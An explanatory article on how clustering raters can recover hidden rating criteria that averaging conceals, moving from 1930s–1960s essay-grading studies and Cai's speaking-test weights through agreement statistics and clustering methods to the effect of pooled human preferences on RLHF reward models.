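# Recovering hidden rating criteria by clustering raters

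## What is a hidden rating criterion, and why does averaging conceal it?

People who rate the same things often apply different standards without saying so. For example, two teachers might mark the same essays, one mostly for argument and the other mostly for grammar, but record only their scores. Clustering raters is a way to recover these separate standards. A researcher groups raters whose scores rise and fall on the same essays, then tries to work out what each group was rewarding. Early studies looked at essay graders. The method now also matters for AI, because developers train chatbots on human ratings and usually pool them.

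A *rater* is a person or model that scores, labels or compares things, and an *item* is anything the rater judges, such as an essay, an image, a chatbot's answer or a pair of answers. A *criterion* is a property of an item that affects a rater's score, such as accuracy. A *rubric* is a stated set of criteria, each with a weight or rule, such as an exam board's mark scheme. A *hidden criterion* affects the ratings but isn't written in any instructions or records. A rater may know that she rewards friendliness, but that criterion is still hidden if people working from the data can't look it up.

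*Severity*, a rater's tendency to score low or high on every criterion, is different from a hidden criterion. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of how instructors assess students' research proposals, instructors who graded during the semester were told to resolve any doubt in the student's favour, because real grades were at stake. Other instructors used the same guidelines without that instruction. One would expect higher marks from the in-semester graders even if everyone looked for the same qualities in a proposal. Language models also differ in severity. In *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), where editors and language models rated news articles, CommandR+ scored strictly on most criteria.

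### Eight answers and four raters

Suppose a chatbot writes eight answers, and four raters score each from 1 to 5. Raters A1 and A2 give 5 to an accurate answer and 1 to any other. Raters B1 and B2 give 5 to a friendly answer and 1 to any other.

| Answers | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: accurate and friendly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and 4: accurate only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
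| 5 and 6: friendly only | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 and 8: neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the averages in the last column will find a simple rubric that starts at 1 and adds 2 points for accuracy and 2 for friendliness. This rubric fits every average exactly, but no rater uses it. It gives a 3 to an answer that is accurate or friendly but not both, and no rater gave any answer a 3.

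The weights in that imaginary rubric are equal only because equal numbers of raters scored for accuracy and for friendliness. If a fifth rater scores for accuracy, the averages for answers 3 and 4 rise to 3.4 and those for 5 and 6 fall to 2.6. Accuracy now seems to matter more, although none of the original raters has changed her mind. A majority vote is worse, because the three accuracy raters outvote the other two. It marks answers 1 to 4 as good and the rest as bad, so friendliness has no effect on the result.

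Cleaning the data can make this worse. With five raters, B1 and B2 are 2.4 points from the average on every contested answer, while the accuracy raters are only 1.6 points away. A filter that removes the raters furthest from the average therefore removes B1 and B2, who hold the minority criterion, and the remaining scores agree perfectly. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite interviews in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise, and they argue that averaging loses information about what a population values.

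If all four raters shared one rubric and made occasional random errors, the errors would tend to cancel, and the average would be a better guide than any single rater. But the average alone doesn't show whether the raters shared a rubric or used different criteria. The individual scores can help show this. Four raters who each weighed both properties equally would all give answer 3 a score of 3, whereas the table has 5, 5, 1 and 1. That evidence is lost if nobody keeps the individual scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets either used one rater per item or merged the raters' labels into one.

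### From a comparison to a trained model

A *preference dataset* is a collection of judgements about which of two or more model answers is better. Developers use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. First, raters compare pairs of answers. Then a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will choose, and in doing so learns to score any answer. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

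The usual formula for the middle stage is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a number *u* and sets

P(raters prefer *a* to *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) / (exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))).

Two answers with equal *u* each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the values of *u* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for the rater, so if raters A1 and B1 choose differently for consistent reasons of their own, the reward model can only treat their disagreement as chance.

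*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. This includes hidden criteria, raters' identities and momentary lapses. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives the average probability that raters prefer an answer to one drawn from the whole set. If the four raters in the example compare answers and toss a coin when their criterion does not separate a pair, the Borda counts are 0.75 for answers that are accurate and friendly, 0.5 for those with one property, and 0.25 for those with neither. This is the same order as the averages gave. With the fifth rater, the accurate-only answers score 0.55 and the friendly-only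 ones 0.45. A chatbot trained against this ranking should learn to give up friendliness whenever it cannot have both, because of who happened to be on the panel.

Comparisons also don't record how much a rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. The few who need the grants need them badly, but every comparison counts equally, so training removes the grant information from the chatbot's answers. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit across raters from comparisons alone.

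Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theory on Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in one half and the more harmless answer in the other. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the mixture, without labels showing which instruction the rater had followed. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the mixed model in 25.1%. On harmless prompts, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful answer 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the mixed model did so 68.2% of the time. So the mixed model had learned both criteria but applied neither reliably. The experiment tested only reward models, but the researchers expect a chatbot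 trained with the mixed model to inherit the weakness, which is reasonable because reward models are used to train chatbots.

Developers also train on other signals, such as rewards that a program can verify. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may make human preferences less important, but note that they remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

### Three sources of disagreement

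A1 and B1 may differ because one of them misunderstood the task, because the instructions were ambiguous, or because they hold different values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish these three causes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They looked for each in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. To do this, they fitted simple rules to each person's labels and compared them with rules fitted to experts' labels.

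Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe when the *user* wrote something harmful, although the question was about the chatbot's reply. Others called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, but the policy did not make clear whether changing the subject was enough. To look for differences in values, the researchers compared demographic groups. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot answered kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest, Millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe and older raters were more likely to accept it. The researchers do not claim that age caused the difference, and the pattern does not prove that values did.

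Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Raters who misread the task need training, ambiguous instructions need rewriting, and a conflict of values needs a decision about whose view should count. The last two are often hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that asks a model to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies that wording has to choose between values.

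Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with experience of rating projects. Their paper, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, lists five sources of disagreement among raters, adding impossibility and identity to error, ambiguity and subjectivity. Impossibility means that the item lacks the information a rater would need. Identity means that the wrong kind of rater did the work, as when a model supplies what should have been human preferences. Some ratings also have no criterion behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

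The eight answers fit all three main explanations, since each could produce the same table of scores. The instruction may have been "score accuracy", and B1 and B2 misread it. It may have been "score how helpful the answer is", and the raters interpreted "helpful" differently. Or it may have been "score what a good assistant ought to say", and the raters all understood it but disagreed about what a good assistant ought to say.

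### What an agreement figure leaves out

Research teams usually check ratings by measuring agreement, and a common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two raters gave the same score, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater kept her usual mix of scores but assigned them independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A1 and B1 agree on four of the eight answers (1, 2, 7 and 8). Each gives 5 half the time and 1 half the time, so we would expect them to agree on half the answers by chance, and their kappa is 0. A1 and A2 have a kappa of 1. Of the six pairs, two have a kappa of 1 and four have a kappa of 0, for an average of 0.33.

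Suppose four raters all score for accuracy, but each randomly gives the wrong one of the two scores about 21% of the time. Over many items, their average kappa is also about 0.33. Adding raters would average out these random errors but would not fix the original problem. Differences in severity can also lower kappa. If A1 is paired with a stricter rater who also scores for accuracy but never gives more than 4, their kappa is again 0.33, even though they reward exactly the same answers.

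Neither kappa nor any other statistic calculated from the table of scores can distinguish the three sources of disagreement, because all three can produce the same table. Teams still act on such figures. Harvey and colleagues describe research on managers who blamed raters for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them, when the instructions or the items were more likely at fault.

Asking the same people to rate the same items again would help identify careless raters, because they contradict themselves. Few papers report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. But retesting would not expose a hidden criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes every retest, even if a colleague takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

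High agreement can be misleading too. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated raters, so that the true label of every item was known, and trained a neural network on the raters' labels. When the simulated raters erred at random, the errors had little effect on the network. When they overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and it looked more accurate than it was because the test labels had the same fault. Where the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8, a level the field took as a guarantee of quality. Reidsma and Carletta advised researchers to examine the form of the disagreement in a dataset instead of arguing over the amount.

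### Two claims

Clustering raters is one way to follow that advice, but it depends on two assumptions that can fail separately. The first is that raters fall into groups. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) relies on this assumption. It clusters raters by how often each pair agrees, needs only anonymous rater IDs, and assumes that raters who agree share a perspective. The raters in the example fall into groups because the example was built that way. Real raters might instead each weigh accuracy and friendliness differently, spread evenly enough that no gap separates one group from another, and many clustering algorithms would still return groups.

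The other claim is that someone can name each group's criterion. The scores show only that A1 and A2 favour answers 1 to 4. If those were also the four longest answers, "length" would fit as well as "accuracy", and deciding between them would take different items or evidence from outside the scores. Even the right name would not recover the lost instruction or the rater's reasons. Oesterling and colleagues likewise say that their method reveals which raters disagree on what, but not why.

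## What did the first studies of essay graders find?

British researchers were pooling essay marks by the 1930s, and they already suspected that the markers wanted different things. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, describe an experiment of about 1934 in which ten teachers marked 75 essays from a secondary school entrance exam by general impression, without a marking scheme. Adding several teachers' marks together gave a more reliable score than one teacher's mark. But the psychologist Cyril Burt, who contributed statistical memoranda to the study, recognised that a general impression combines separate elements, which readers may value very differently. The county of Devon still began averaging four teachers' marks in 1940, on the entrance essays of some 2,500 children.

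### Correlating raters instead of tests

American researchers later looked for those differences with inverted factor analysis. In ordinary factor analysis, a researcher gives many people several tests, calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, and looks for a few underlying abilities, or *factors*, that would account for all the correlations. The inverted version treats the raters as the tests. The researcher correlates each pair of raters across the essays they both marked, then looks for a few shared standards that would explain who agrees with whom.

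With two factors, the method assumes that rater *r*'s mark for essay *e*, once on a common scale, is

*z*(*r*, *e*) = *a*(*r*)*F*(*e*) + *b*(*r*)*G*(*e*) + *u*(*r*, *e*).

Here *F*(*e*) and *G*(*e*) are the essay's standing on the two factors, which might be argument and grammar. The *loadings* *a*(*r*) and *b*(*r*) measure how closely the rater's marks follow each factor, and *u* is the remaining part of her marks, which no other rater shares. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between raters *r* and *s* is *a*(*r*)*a*(*s*) + *b*(*r*)*b*(*s*). The researcher estimates the loadings from the correlations, then has to decide what *F* and *G* represent.

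Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by her spread puts marks on a common scale and removes differences in severity. A1 and the stricter accuracy rater have a correlation of 1, although their kappa was only 0.33.

But more than one set of factors can produce the same correlations. In the example of the eight answers, A1 and A2 correlate perfectly, as do B1 and B2, and the correlation between an A rater and a B rater is 0. In one solution, the A raters load 1 on an accuracy factor and 0 on a friendliness factor, while the B raters load 0 on accuracy and 1 on friendliness. In another, all four raters load 0.71 on a factor for general merit, while on a second factor the A raters load 0.71 and the B raters −0.71. Both solutions reproduce the correlations exactly. The first describes two groups with different standards, and the second describes four people who agree about general merit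 but differ in emphasis. The "general merit" in the second solution is the average score, which no rater used. Researchers choose between such solutions in a step called *rotation*, usually by preferring one in which each rater loads heavily on only a few factors.

The psychologist William Stephenson wrote about the inverted technique in the mid-1930s and developed it into Q methodology, which social scientists still use to study opinions. Each participant ranks a set of statement cards, usually on a bell-shaped grid with room for most of them in the middle. The researcher correlates the participants' rankings and interprets each factor as a shared viewpoint. Everyone has to assign the same set of ranks, so nobody can be more severe than anyone else. Participants also explain their placements during or just after the sort, which helps the researcher interpret the factors. A researcher studying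 essay raters has to infer their standards from how they rate essays, which differ in many ways at once, rather than from how they sort statements of opinion.

Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, used the inverted method on 20 raters and 38 essays. They found one large general factor, meaning that the raters agreed considerably, and three weak factors, each shared by only some of the raters. The weak factors might have been consistent schools of thought about what makes a good essay, but Torgerson and Green warned that they might equally have arisen by chance. With 38 essays, two unrelated sets of marks will have a correlation outside ±0.32 about one time in twenty, so nine or ten of the 190 pairs of raters would look related by chance.

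### Fifty-three raters and 300 papers

A decade later, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, analysed the grades that 53 raters gave to 300 papers by college freshmen. The raters were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They used nine grades and received no criteria or standards, because the researchers wanted to see how people grade without controls. The researchers aimed to identify the common causes of disagreement, as a first step towards closer agreement in judging college applicants' writing.

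Every paper received at least five of the nine possible grades, and 94% received at least seven. The researchers found this disturbing, but with 53 raters, a single eccentric one can increase the number of different grades a paper receives, and differences in severity spread the grades further. The correlations between raters are more informative. The median was 0.31, so the grades of a typical pair shared only about 10% of their variance. The average correlation ranged from 0.22 for business executives to 0.41 for English teachers.

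Raters in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, which is not what we would expect if each profession had its own standard. This can happen if every rater follows the same standard but some follow it more consistently than others. Suppose the correlation is 0.22 between two executives and 0.41 between two English teachers. Their loadings on the shared standard are the square roots of these correlations, about 0.47 for an executive and 0.64 for an English teacher. The correlation between an executive and an English teacher should then be 0.47 × 0.64, or 0.30, which is higher than the 0.22 between two executives. So the pattern gives no reason to think that executives had a standard of their own. Grouping raters by occupation would probably have missed most of the important differences between them.

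Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variability in the grades to random error or to the preferences of individual raters. The two are counted together because factor analysis can't separate them. If only one rater rewards wit, her preference contributes only to *u*, as do the random errors of a tired rater, so the method can't recover her criterion even if she applies it consistently to every paper.

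Even with so much disagreement, the average over all the raters would have been very stable. If every pair of raters correlated at 0.31, the standard formula for pooled ratings implies that the averages of two panels of 53 raters would correlate at 0.96. A reproducible average therefore doesn't show that raters share a standard.

The researchers found a substantial core of agreement on general merit in the rest of the variability, plus five "schools of thought", which they named "ideas", "form" (the organisation of the paper), "flavour" (roughly, style and personality), "mechanics" and "wording". The schools were not separate groups of raters, because a rater could load on several factors, and the loadings were often modest. According to Haswell and Elliot, sixteen of the 53 raters reached a loading of 0.25 on the first factor, more raters than on any other factor. If the factors had been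 independent, a loading of 0.25 would have explained about 6% of the variance in a rater's grades.

However, the factors were correlated. An appendix to the 1961 report gives the correlations, which a single further factor could account for. The researchers explained that their choice of rotation had discounted this general agreement. Haswell and Elliot consider this shared factor the key finding because it suggests that the raters were responding to one overall quality, which is what a single holistic score tries to measure.

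The evidence doesn't fully support that interpretation. The students varied widely in ability, and a student who argues well often spells well too. Raters who cared only about ideas would therefore have preferred many of the same papers as raters who cared only about mechanics, so their grades would have been correlated even without a shared standard. A general factor can come from the essays as well as from the raters. To tell which, a researcher would need papers in which the quality of the ideas varies independently of the mechanics.

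### How the schools got their names

The raters also wrote comments on the papers. The researchers grouped the raters by the grades they gave and used the comments to help work out what each group was looking for. If raters with high loadings on a factor often complained about spelling and punctuation, for example, "mechanics" would be a reasonable name for that factor.

The match between comments and grades is better evidence than the grades alone, because raters who give similar grades don't have to write similar comments. But the comments came from the same people, about the same papers. A rater who disliked a paper for its dull argument might have justified the low grade by pointing to a comma splice, because such errors are easy to point to. The researchers also needed a name for every factor, and with so many comments they could probably have found a plausible one even for a chance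 grouping. A stronger test would have been to correct the spelling in some of the papers and send them out again. If the name "mechanics" was right, grades should have risen most among the raters in that group.

In 1966 Diederich adapted the factors into a marking scale for schools. It had eight criteria, each with five levels, and teachers added up the weighted results. Later writers on assessment criticised the 1961 study for reducing the judgement of writing to a short list, and one charged that it had "set out to simplify and standardize" it. Haswell had once made a similar criticism, but in *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014) he defends Diederich, arguing that he meant the scale to give teachers who disagreed about a paper a shared vocabulary, not to give the paper a single score. The scale was a legitimate rule for future marking, but it would be a poor description of the original raters, because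 it applies all the criteria at the same fixed weights for every rater, and the study had found people who weighted them differently.

### Weights from imaginary test-takers

Cai (2012), in *Weighting Patterns and Rater Variability in an English as a Foreign Language Speaking Test*, avoided the problem of correlated criteria by having raters mark imaginary students. The raters were 126 Chinese college teachers who were about to mark a national speaking test for students of English. Towards the end of their training day, each received 120 bar charts, one per student, showing scores on five criteria: topic relevance, richness of content, organisation, pronunciation and intonation, and grammar and vocabulary. A computer had generated the scores at random, so a student with excellent pronunciation was no more likely than anyone else to have good grammar. The rater gave each student one overall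 mark, usually after 15 to 20 seconds.

For each rater, Cai then ran a regression, which finds the combination of the five scores that best predicts her overall marks. The relative weight of a criterion was

*w* = *β* × *r* / *R*²,

where *β* is the criterion's standardised coefficient in the regression, *r* is its correlation with the rater's marks, and *R*² is the share of the variance in her marks that all five criteria explain together. Each rater's weights add up to 1. On average the criteria explained 78% of the variance, although for one rater the figure was only 40%.

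When the criteria are uncorrelated, *β* and *r* are equal, so *w* is proportional to the square of the coefficient and exaggerates the differences between criteria. If one criterion has four times the relative weight of another, improving it by one point raises the rater's mark only twice as much as improving the other by one point.

Cai clustered the raters by the weight they gave each criterion and settled on three types. The table shows the average weights for each type.

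| Type | Raters | Relevance | Richness | Organisation | Grammar and vocabulary | Pronunciation and intonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-oriented | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 82 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Form-oriented | 24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

The group names are broader than the numbers justify. The "balanced" raters gave 73% of their weight to the three content criteria, not far below the 80% that the "content-oriented" raters gave. Topic relevance sets the content-oriented raters apart. The form-oriented raters gave grammar and vocabulary almost the same weight as the balanced raters did, and stood out only for the weight they gave pronunciation and intonation.

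The pronunciation group seems robust. The raters worked in two successive cohorts, and when Cai clustered each separately, a group with a high weight on pronunciation appeared both times. The content group is less stable. In the first cohort it consisted of seven raters who cared mostly about relevance, but in the second it was eleven raters who gave richness the most weight. When Cai combined the cohorts, one clustering method produced a content group of 33 raters distinguished by the weight they gave richness, while the method behind the table produced a group of 20 distinguished by the weight they gave relevance. Four clusters also fitted the combined data nearly as well as three. Cai draws the types as positions on a continuum, which may be more accurate than treating them as separate groups.

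Cai also reported that the three types differed significantly on all five weights, but this adds little because the clustering had used the same weights to separate the raters. Cai's other checks used new evidence. In one, 21 raters listened to recordings of five real students, stopping after each short segment to give marks and explain them. At the end they said which criterion they valued most. The raters' types broadly matched these answers and how they marked the recordings. Cai interviewed whoever finished the day's marking first, so the 21 were not a random sample.

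As another check, Cai analysed the marks that 33 of the raters gave in the actual test. The form-oriented raters were the most severe overall and the content-oriented raters the most lenient. The form-oriented raters were even stricter on pronunciation than their general severity would predict, but more lenient than expected on grammar and vocabulary. This suggests that their main concern was pronunciation rather than form as a whole. The overall difference in severity could also come from how the raters weighted the criteria. If most students had a strong accent but plenty to say, raters who weighted pronunciation heavily would give lower marks even if they were no harsher than the others.

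Raters could respond only to what was on the bar charts, so the method couldn't have detected a preference for confident speakers or a familiar accent. Raters also didn't have to decide how relevant or fluent a student was, and in a real test much of the disagreement might come from those decisions.

### What raters say they value

Asking raters what matters to them takes much less work than inferring it from their marks, as Cai did. In 2008 Thomas Eckes asked 64 raters of a German-language exam how important they considered each of nine criteria, on a four-point scale. He clustered the raters by these stated weights and reported six types in *Rater Types in Writing Performance Assessments*.

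The criteria raters say are important can differ from the ones that affect their marks, even if everyone is honest. A rater can call all nine criteria very important, but she has to trade them off when she gives a single mark to an essay that is strong on some and weak on others. A criterion can also be important to her without affecting her marks, for example if she would fail any essay that ignored the question but every essay answers it. Raters also tend to name the criteria in their training materials, particularly if they think somebody is checking.

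Raters may also misjudge how they form an impression. In Cai's interviews, one rater said that a student had poor pronunciation but had made his points towards the end, so she would raise his pronunciation mark. Content had influenced a score that she thought was for pronunciation. Pronunciation can also colour or mask a rater's judgement of everything else, and Cai found that form-oriented raters were the most susceptible to this. Such a rater could sincerely say that she values content most, even though her marks follow the student's accent.

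## How are raters grouped from their scores alone?

Most rating datasets contain only scores, each attached to an item and an anonymous rater ID. To look for groups, a researcher puts the scores in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. She then adjusts for how severe each rater is, measures how similar each pair of rows is, and runs a clustering algorithm, usually after deciding how many groups it should return. Her choices in these steps can change which raters are grouped together.

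### Two severe raters

Suppose two severe raters join the four who scored the chatbot's eight answers. A3 scores for accuracy, like A1 and A2, but gives accurate answers only a 2 and all others a 1. B3 does the same for friendliness.

| Raters | Answers 1 and 2 (both) | 3 and 4 (accurate only) | 5 and 6 (friendly only) | 7 and 8 (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
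| B1 and B2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The most direct way to compare two raters is to take the difference between their scores for each answer, square it, and add up the squares. A3 and B3 differ by 1 point on four answers, so their squared distance is 4. A3 and A1 differ by 3 points on four answers, so their squared distance is 36. By this measure, A3 is much closer to B3, who uses a different criterion, than to A1, who shares A3's criterion.

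The popular clustering algorithm *k-means* works with these distances. The researcher chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm looks for *k* centres that lie as close as possible to the raters. Fu and Perry (2017), in *Estimating the number of clusters using cross-validation*, write the quantity to minimise as

*W*(*A*) = Σᵢ min ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is rater *i*'s row of scores, *A* is the set of centres, and the minimum picks out the centre *a* nearest to that rater. The algorithm usually starts with centres chosen at random. It assigns each rater to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its raters, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

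| Grouping of the raw scores | *W* |
|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 and B1, B2, B3 | 48 |
| A1, A2, A3, B3 and B1, B2 | 45 |
| A1, A2 and B1, B2 and A3, B3 | 2 |

With two groups, k-means gets its lowest total, 45, by putting both severe raters in one criterion's group. The table shows them with A1 and A2, but putting them with B1 and B2 also gives 45. The correct split gives 48. A run that started from the correct split would stay there, because each rater is nearest to the centre of her own group. But the result depends on the starting point, so software usually tries many and keeps the split with the lowest total. Here, trying more starting points makes a wrong split more likely. Asking for three groups doesn't help either, because the third group consists of A3 and B3, who have only their severity in common.

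### Removing each rater's mean and spread

The usual remedy is to standardise each row, as in inverted factor analysis, using the rater's mean and standard deviation:

*z*(*r*, *j*) = (*x*(*r*, *j*) − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*).

All three accuracy raters now have the same row, with +1 for answers 1 to 4 and −1 for the rest. The friendliness raters share a different row. The squared distance between two raters is 0 if they use the same criterion and 16 otherwise, so k-means with two groups gives the correct split, with a total within-group squared distance of 0.

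Correlation performs the same adjustment, because it is the average product of two raters' standardised scores:

*r*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *z*(*r*₁, *j*) *z*(*r*₂, *j*).

With the severe raters included, the correlations are still 1 within each criterion and 0 between criteria. Subtracting each correlation *r* from 1 gives a distance of 0 for perfectly correlated raters, 1 for uncorrelated raters and 2 for exact opposites. The squared Euclidean distance between two raters' standardised scores on *n* items is 2*n*(1 − *r*), so clustering on standardised scores uses the same information as clustering on correlations.

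Standardising scores can cause problems. A rater who gives every item the same score has no spread to divide by, so nobody can place her in a group. If a rater gives 4 to everything except for a single 3, standardising turns that 3 into an extreme score, even if it was a slip. If raters scored different items, a rater who happened to receive good answers will look lenient, and subtracting her mean can remove the quality of those answers rather than any leniency.

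For labels such as "positive", "negative" and "neutral", researchers often use Cohen's kappa instead and take 1 − κ as the distance. A difference in severity lowers kappa, so in the example the distance is 0 between A1 and A2 but 0.67 between A1 and A3. The distance is 1 between any accuracy rater and any friendliness rater, so A3 is still nearer to her own group, but by a smaller margin than with correlation.

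With yes/no labels, neither measure fully removes severity. Suppose two raters would rank a set of texts from most to least offensive in the same order, but one calls the top 20% offensive and the other the top 80%. Their correlation is only 0.25 and their kappa 0.12, so a clustering algorithm could easily separate them, even though they differ only in their threshold for calling a text offensive.

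### Building groups one merger at a time

*Hierarchical clustering* needs only the distances between raters, whereas k-means needs a row of numbers for each rater so that it can calculate averages. Each rater starts as a group of one, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two nearest groups until all the raters are in a single group. A tree diagram called a *dendrogram* records the distance at which each merger happened, and the researcher cuts the tree at some height to obtain the groups.

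The researcher also has to define the distance between two groups. *Average linkage* uses the average over all pairs with one rater from each group, while *maximum linkage* uses the most distant pair. Maximum linkage is stricter, since one distant pair can keep two groups apart. In the example, both rules give the same tree from the kappa distances. A1 merges with A2 and B1 with B2 at a distance of 0, the severe raters, A3 and B3, join their own groups at 0.67, and the two groups merge at 1. A cut between 0.67 and 1 gives the correct split. A lower cut, such as 0.5, leaves A3 and B3 on their own.

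### When raters share few items

In most real datasets, each rater has scored only a small part of the collection, so researchers have to calculate the similarity between two raters from the items both have scored. The result depends on which items those are. For example, the correlation between A1 and B1 is 0 over all eight answers, but it would be 1 if they had both scored only answers 1, 2, 7 and 8, and −1 if they had both scored only answers 3 to 6.

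Even with a fair sample of items, correlations between raters who share few items are often extreme. Two unrelated raters who share ten items will have a correlation outside ±0.63 about one time in twenty, and with five items the range widens to ±0.88. Many of the highest similarities therefore come from the pairs with the least evidence, and a clustering algorithm gives them as much weight as similarities based on hundreds of items. GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled for emotion, has 82 raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that the busiest labelled about 4,800 comments and the least busy only three, so the least busy rater can share at most three items with anyone else. A researcher can set a minimum overlap, but this excludes raters who labelled few items.

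Inconsistent raters cause a similar problem. In *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings*, Löffler, Zanca and colleagues (2022) showed 18 people scenes from a football match and asked them to pick which of eight other scenes was most similar to each, or skip the question. The researchers repeated at least 20 of the questions later in the session. Participants gave the same response about 50% of the time on average, ranging from 25% to 75%. Picking at random would have matched 12.5% of the time.

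This consistency limits how well two people can agree. If two participants had the same idea of similarity and each repeated her choices half the time, they would match each other only half the time. So Löffler and colleagues looked for groups whose members agreed with one another roughly as well as individuals agreed with themselves. Using maximum linkage, they found several small groups, including one of four people. Less consistent participants also agreed less with everyone else, so clustering can leave an inconsistent rater outside the group whose standard she shares.

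One way to handle a sparse table is to summarise each rater before comparing raters. In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd* (2015), people labelled images for attributes such as "open", but nobody labelled every image. The researchers fitted a short list of numbers to each rater and another to each image, so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results approximated the rater's known label for that image. They then clustered the raters by running k-means on their lists. This method can compare two raters who labelled none of the same images, provided that other raters connect them through a chain of shared images.

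The EXIST 2024 dataset, in which people marked tweets as sexist or not, has no such chains. Its 348 English raters worked in 58 separate sets of six, and each set labelled about 57 tweets that no other set saw. Only 870 of the 60,378 possible pairs of raters share any tweets. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each rater by three figures: how often they said "sexist", how often they agreed with the majority of their set, and the entropy of their labels, which measures how evenly they divided them between yes and no.

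None of these figures shows *which* tweets a rater called sexist. A rater who objects to insults and one who objects to stereotypes would land in the same group if they objected equally often and agreed with their majorities equally often. For yes/no labels, the entropy follows from the yes rate, so it adds no information. K-means divided the English raters into three groups with average yes rates of 22%, 44% and 64%. These groups have different labelling tendencies, as the researchers wanted, but they may reflect severity more than criteria.

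### Choosing the number of groups

Minimising the k-means total doesn't determine the number of groups, because the total can keep falling as centres are added until every distinct row has its own centre. Researchers often plot the total against *k* and look for an "elbow", where the curve stops falling steeply. Fu and Perry note that finding the elbow takes subjective judgement and that the approach can easily fail.

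A common alternative is the *silhouette*. For each rater, let *a* be her average distance to the others in her group and *b* her average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Her silhouette is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

An *s* near 1 means the rater is much closer to her own group, and a negative *s* means she is closer to another. The researcher averages *s* across raters and chooses the *k* with the highest average. *On the discovery of social roles in large scale social systems* (2015) gives the usual interpretation, that 0.5 to 0.7 indicates reasonable separation and anything above 0.7 indicates very good separation.

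On the six raters' raw scores, the correct split has an average silhouette of 0.38, while the wrong two-way split has 0.56 and the three-way split that groups the severe raters together has 0.89. A researcher who skipped standardisation would therefore seem to have excellent evidence that the severe raters belong together, even though they have no criterion in common. On standardised scores, the correct split has a silhouette of 1.

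The silhouette is also undefined for a single group, so it can't show that the raters form no distinct groups. Researchers sometimes choose a number of groups with a lower silhouette. For the 390 Spanish raters in EXIST, the silhouette was 0.465 with two groups and 0.349 with three, but Mohammadi and colleagues used three. One of the two groups would have included raters who called anywhere from 7% to 89% of tweets sexist, and using three matched the English design. Using three was reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted to train one language model per labelling tendency, but the data didn't determine the number of Spanish groups. For the English raters, three groups did have the highest silhouette, but it was only 0.43.

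*Stability* methods repeat the clustering on different samples and check whether the same groups reappear, using a measure such as the adjusted Rand index. Cai made a check of this kind by clustering two cohorts of teachers separately, and the pronunciation group appeared in both. Stability helps rule out groups that depend on a few odd ratings, but not groups that reflect severity, because a strict rater is likely to be strict in every sample.

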